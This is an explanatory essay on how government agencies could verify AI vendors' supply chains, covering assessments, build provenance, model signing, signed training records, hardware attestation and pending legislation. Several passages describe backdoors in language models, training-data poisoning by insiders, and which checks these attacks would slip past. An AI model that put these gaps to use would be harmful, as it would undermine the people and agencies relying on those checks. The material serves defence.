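An outside assessor reads a company's policies, interviews its staff and tests some of its controls. The attestation form accepted an assessment in place of a signature, but few companies had reason to pay for one. The Pentagon went further with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that contractors protect sensitive government information. Companies can assess themselves in the first phase. The second phase would have required independent assessments of many contractors from 10 November 2026 (Alspach,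 2026), but the Pentagon suspended it in July.

The main complaint was the burden on small and medium-sized firms. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number of assessors at around 100, but experts thought the programme needed thousands to bring down fees and waiting times. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for views on reform, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half of them supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few assessments by its own staff.

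Davies also objected that an assessment describes a company at one moment. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. An assessor can't detect an attack that happens after the assessment, and LiteLLM's certificates didn't stop TeamPCP. But a self-assessment has the same limit and isn't independent. Her objection supports adding continuous monitoring more than it supports dropping the assessor. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow its policies, and Davies acknowledged that it still had to work this out. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

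An agency would learn little about a model even from a full CMMC assessment. The assessor checks the controls in NIST SP 800-171, which protect sensitive government information. The example vendor could therefore pass while leaving its training examples open to anyone in the company, as long as they contained no such information.

### Signed build provenance

A build platform can record its own work and sign the record with its own key, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. The record lists the source code the platform fetched, the process it ran and the hash of the resulting file. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the file it received. The in-toto framework gives these records a standard form and covers several steps in a row, so the customer can also check that each step used the file the previous step produced.

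How much such a record is worth depends on who could have forged it. The Build track of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public specification, defines three levels.

| Level | What the supplier does | Who could still forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides a record of how it built the software, perhaps unsigned | Almost anyone |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted platform that signs the record | Someone prepared to attack the platform, which may be easy |
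| 3 | Uses a hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Someone who can exploit a flaw "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries" |

The second level mostly deters people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. The third should stop an insider or someone with stolen credentials from tampering with a build. It is meant to hold against "most adversaries", which probably doesn't include the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Reaching the third level usually requires significant changes to a company's build platform.

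A build record also can't show that the source code is safe. A record tying XZ's releases to its public repository might have exposed the backdoor, but Jia Tan could have put all the malicious code in the repository instead. SLSA has since added a separate track for source code.

An AI company can use build provenance for the ordinary software around its model. But Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that SLSA largely does not address problems specific to AI, such as where the training data came from.

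### Reproducible builds

A signed record still depends on the platform that signed it. With a reproducible build, a second party compiles the same source code with the same tools on its own machines and gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If the two files differ, something went wrong on one side. An attacker who controls only the vendor's build server can't alter the file undetected, because they would have to make the same change on the second party's machines. An attacker could still succeed by corrupting the source code or a compiler that both parties use.

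Developers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which a tool reads files. They also have to give the source code to whoever repeats the build, which is easy for open-source software. A company with secret code would need an assessor it trusts. If someone had rebuilt Orion from clean source code on separate machines, comparing the two builds would have revealed the SVR's addition.

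It would be very useful to do the same with a model, by repeating the training and comparing the weights. One difficulty is that training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. The developer can handle this by recording the seed, the number from which a computer generates all the others.

Hardware causes more trouble because computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. On a chip that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 does the same. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split a sum among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Real chips keep more digits, but a tiny difference at one step affects every later step. The final weights then differ slightly,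 and their hashes are completely different. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows the computation, but a different kind of chip may still give a different result.

Repeating the work also costs about as much as doing it the first time, so checking a $100 million pretraining run would take roughly another $100 million. Repeating the training of the example vendor's adapter is more realistic, since a small fine-tuning run might take a few hours on the same model of chip. But if the contractor's examples were poisoned, the second run would reproduce the backdoor.

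Researchers have proposed a check called proof-of-learning that takes less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the checker reruns the training between only a few of them. Because of the hardware differences, the checker has to accept results that are only close, which gives a forger room to invent a training history. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites a 2023 paper titled "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think".

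### Signatures on model files

A customer that can't regenerate the weights can at least check who released them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. The developer's tool hashes every file in the release, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration, lists the hashes in one document, and signs that document with a private key. The recipient's tool checks the signature with the matching public key and hashes the files again. If an attacker has changed a file, its hash won't match the one in the signed list.

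The developer can sign the model with its own key or through Sigstore, an open-source project that ties a signature to an online account. With Sigstore, the recipient has to specify which account it expects. Otherwise, an altered model that an attacker signed with their own account would pass the signature check.

A valid signature shows that the named developer released these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't help if an attacker changed the weights before the developer signed them, stole the signing key, or took over the developer's account. OpenAI replaced its signing certificate after the Axios attack because of the risk that the key had been stolen. Sharif adds, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that signing a model's files doesn't cover where its training data came from or the answers it gives.

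Signing a model takes little effort. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool that signs a model with one command and verifies it with another. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that NVIDIA is adopting it for its NGC catalogue of models. The foundation is also working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) on adding information such as training data sources and the hardware used. CoSAI approved a paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. However, if a developer signs a false statement about its data, the signature will only prove who made the statement.

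### Signed records of training runs

A training platform can keep the same kind of record as a build platform. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) presents a prototype in which the developer uploads a dataset, a base model and some settings but can't run its own code. The platform trains the model in a sealed container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and an SBOM for AI. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the result.

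Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That added about 3% to the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to the longest. The tests used small models on one consumer graphics card. Hashing a large model would take longer but would still be a small part of the total time.

The prototype detected changes to any of the files it had recorded. It doesn't detect poisoned data in a valid format, and an attacker who escaped from the container or stole the signing key could produce false records. Its restriction on code also limits it to certain simple models, so the example vendor couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model.

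Who runs the platform matters, because if the example vendor recorded its own training and signed the record with its own key, the agency would just have a more detailed self-attestation. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. The platform is currently a proof of concept and not meant for real products.

Other researchers concentrate on the data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a hash tree, which reduces a whole dataset to one hash. A computer hashes each example with its label, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left. If someone changes a single label, the last hash changes too, and the training program won't start. Anyone can also prove that an example belongs to the set without showing the rest, which takes about 20 hashes for a million examples. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent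 ML Pipelines* (2026) goes further by recording when training actually used each example.

A developer that wants to keep its data secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses this method to prove which batches of data a developer used in fine-tuning. It also describes work on proving statistical facts about a private dataset. The example vendor might prove, for instance, what share of its examples came from the labelling contractor. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use special hardware instead, because they consider zero-knowledge methods unable to meet their requirements for this kind of proof, which include efficiency and scale.

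### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which programs they run. The processor isolates a program and its data so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter them. It hashes what it has loaded and signs the hashes with a key that software outside the isolated area can't reach. A customer checks the signature with the chip maker's help, then compares the hashes with the values it expects. This removes the need to trust whoever runs the data centre, which is important for a vendor that rents its machines.

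Chantasantitam and colleagues combined a security feature of Intel's processors with NVIDIA's H100, a chip for training AI. Datasets too large for the protected memory stay on an ordinary disk, and training reads them in random order. The system hashes each example as it arrives and combines the hashes so that the result doesn't depend on the order. If someone alters an example on the disk during training, the final combined hash won't match.

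The system added less than 11% overhead to common operations. The researchers aimed for low overhead relative to the same work on protected machines, so a company moving from unprotected ones might see a larger increase. In preliminary tests, a similar earlier system by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas* (2025), added less than 8% to training time, but support for attesting AI chips was still poor then. In November 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* extended the approach to proving that a machine had carried out particular operations, and used formally verified code for some of the security checks.

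This is the first kind of evidence that would still hold if hackers took over the vendor's servers. It's weaker against someone with physical access to the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the lines between processor and memory, and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a history of such inference attacks against Intel's technology. A state adversary with an agent in the data centre might manage either kind of attack. Everyone also has to trust the chip makers.

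Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already rent out machines with these chips, and AI companies are exploring them. No federal rule described so far requires a vendor to use them.

### Testing by a government team

The methods above document how a vendor made its product, but a government team can instead attack the finished product. Testers could try to trick the example vendor's assistant with text hidden in a document and, with the vendor's permission, try to break into the machines the vendor uses for training. This testing requires scarce experts and must be repeated when the product changes, but the agency doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of the product.

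A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, especially if an adversary has planted a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three words from a list of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million a second would take about four years. Testers can search more efficiently than that, but an adversary can also choose a longer trigger.

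The government already does some testing. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it in operations, and GSA's clause allows automated tests of a contractor's model. Congress has also told the Pentagon to write, by June 2027, a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

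### The example vendor signs its model

Suppose the developer of the base model signs its releases, and the vendor wants to give the agency the best evidence it can. It would take these steps:

1. It downloads the base model, checks the developer's signature and confirms that the file format can't run hidden code.
2. It reduces the office examples to one hash with a hash tree and publishes that hash before training.
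3. It fine-tunes on rented machines with secure hardware, which sign a record of the base model, the examples, the training program and the finished adapter.
4. It signs the adapter and the system prompt together, and builds the web application on a platform at SLSA's third level.
5. It runs the assistant on secure hardware too, so that the server can prove which files it has loaded.

Tan and colleagues propose that the vendor first use an automatic gate that admits a file, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. Their paper contains only a design and a test plan, so nobody yet knows how often the gate would hold up harmless models.

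| Part of the assistant | What the agency can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | These are the files the developer signed | The developer's training data and the security of its machines |
| Office examples | Nobody has changed them since the vendor published the hash | The people who wrote them |
| Adapter | The recorded program made it from this base model and these examples | The chip makers, and everyone with physical access to the machines |
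| Web application | The platform built it from the recorded source code | The source code and the platform's operator |
| Running service | The server has loaded the signed files | That the vendor sends all the agency's requests to that server |

The last row matters because the agency can't itself hash the weights on the vendor's server. The agency also needs someone who can read this evidence and knows which values to expect.

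An intruder who swapped the adapter after release would now fail, because the signature wouldn't match. If the intruder replaced it between training and signing, the vendor would unknowingly sign the wrong file, and the signature would be valid. The agency could find the change by comparing the signed file with the one in the hardware's record. A disloyal worker at the labelling contractor who poisoned the examples would get past every check, because the vendor would hash those examples accurately, train on them and sign the backdoored adapter.

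### Proposals to require such evidence

Congress has come closest in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The section explicitly covers model weights and training data, which the attestation form did not mention, and lists theft, tampering, data poisoning and disloyal insiders among the risks. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework.

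Section 1513 calls for security requirements that increase with the risk. For the most capable systems, they should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section doesn't specify what evidence a company must provide, so the Pentagon could ask for hardware attestation or settle for another signed form.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the framework or the report. Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's independent assessments a month after the report was due. CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finish, so AI companies may wait a long time for final rules. The neighbouring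 Section 1512 also required the Pentagon to give Congress a review by 31 August of how it secures AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

A Senate bill would require some AI vendors to provide more information sooner. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October 2026. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, would have to report who has access to their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report stolen weights within 72 hours. This is still self-attestation, but it would be harder for a company to be vague about who has access to its weights than about its "good-faith effort". The frequent certifications would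 also address Davies's complaint that assessments go out of date.

### Cost, secrets and small firms

The usual objection is cost. Research prototypes suggest that the technical measures are cheap to run, but their figures leave out the engineers needed to set them up and maintain them. CMMC shows that a programme can become unaffordable for small firms even when each requirement looks reasonable. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. But *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, argues that purchasing requirements give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start.

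Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, since a complete training record would show a competitor where the data came from and how the developer used them. Hashes and hardware attestation largely address this concern. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their system so that the customer never sees the dataset or the model. But the hash of a secret dataset shows only that the vendor used that dataset. An agency can't learn whether the data were any good unless someone has examined them, so a vendor with secret data would still have to give an assessor access to them.

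The effect on small firms is the most serious problem, and the answers to it are only partial. A contract threshold like the one in the Senate bill would exempt the example vendor, but attackers might then prefer small suppliers. A shared platform could produce the evidence for firms that can't build their own system, as hosted build services do for software, but a small company with an unusual training method might be unable to sell to the government until the platform supported that method. The government could start with steps that already take little effort, by asking every AI vendor to check the signature on any model it downloads and to sign what it releases.
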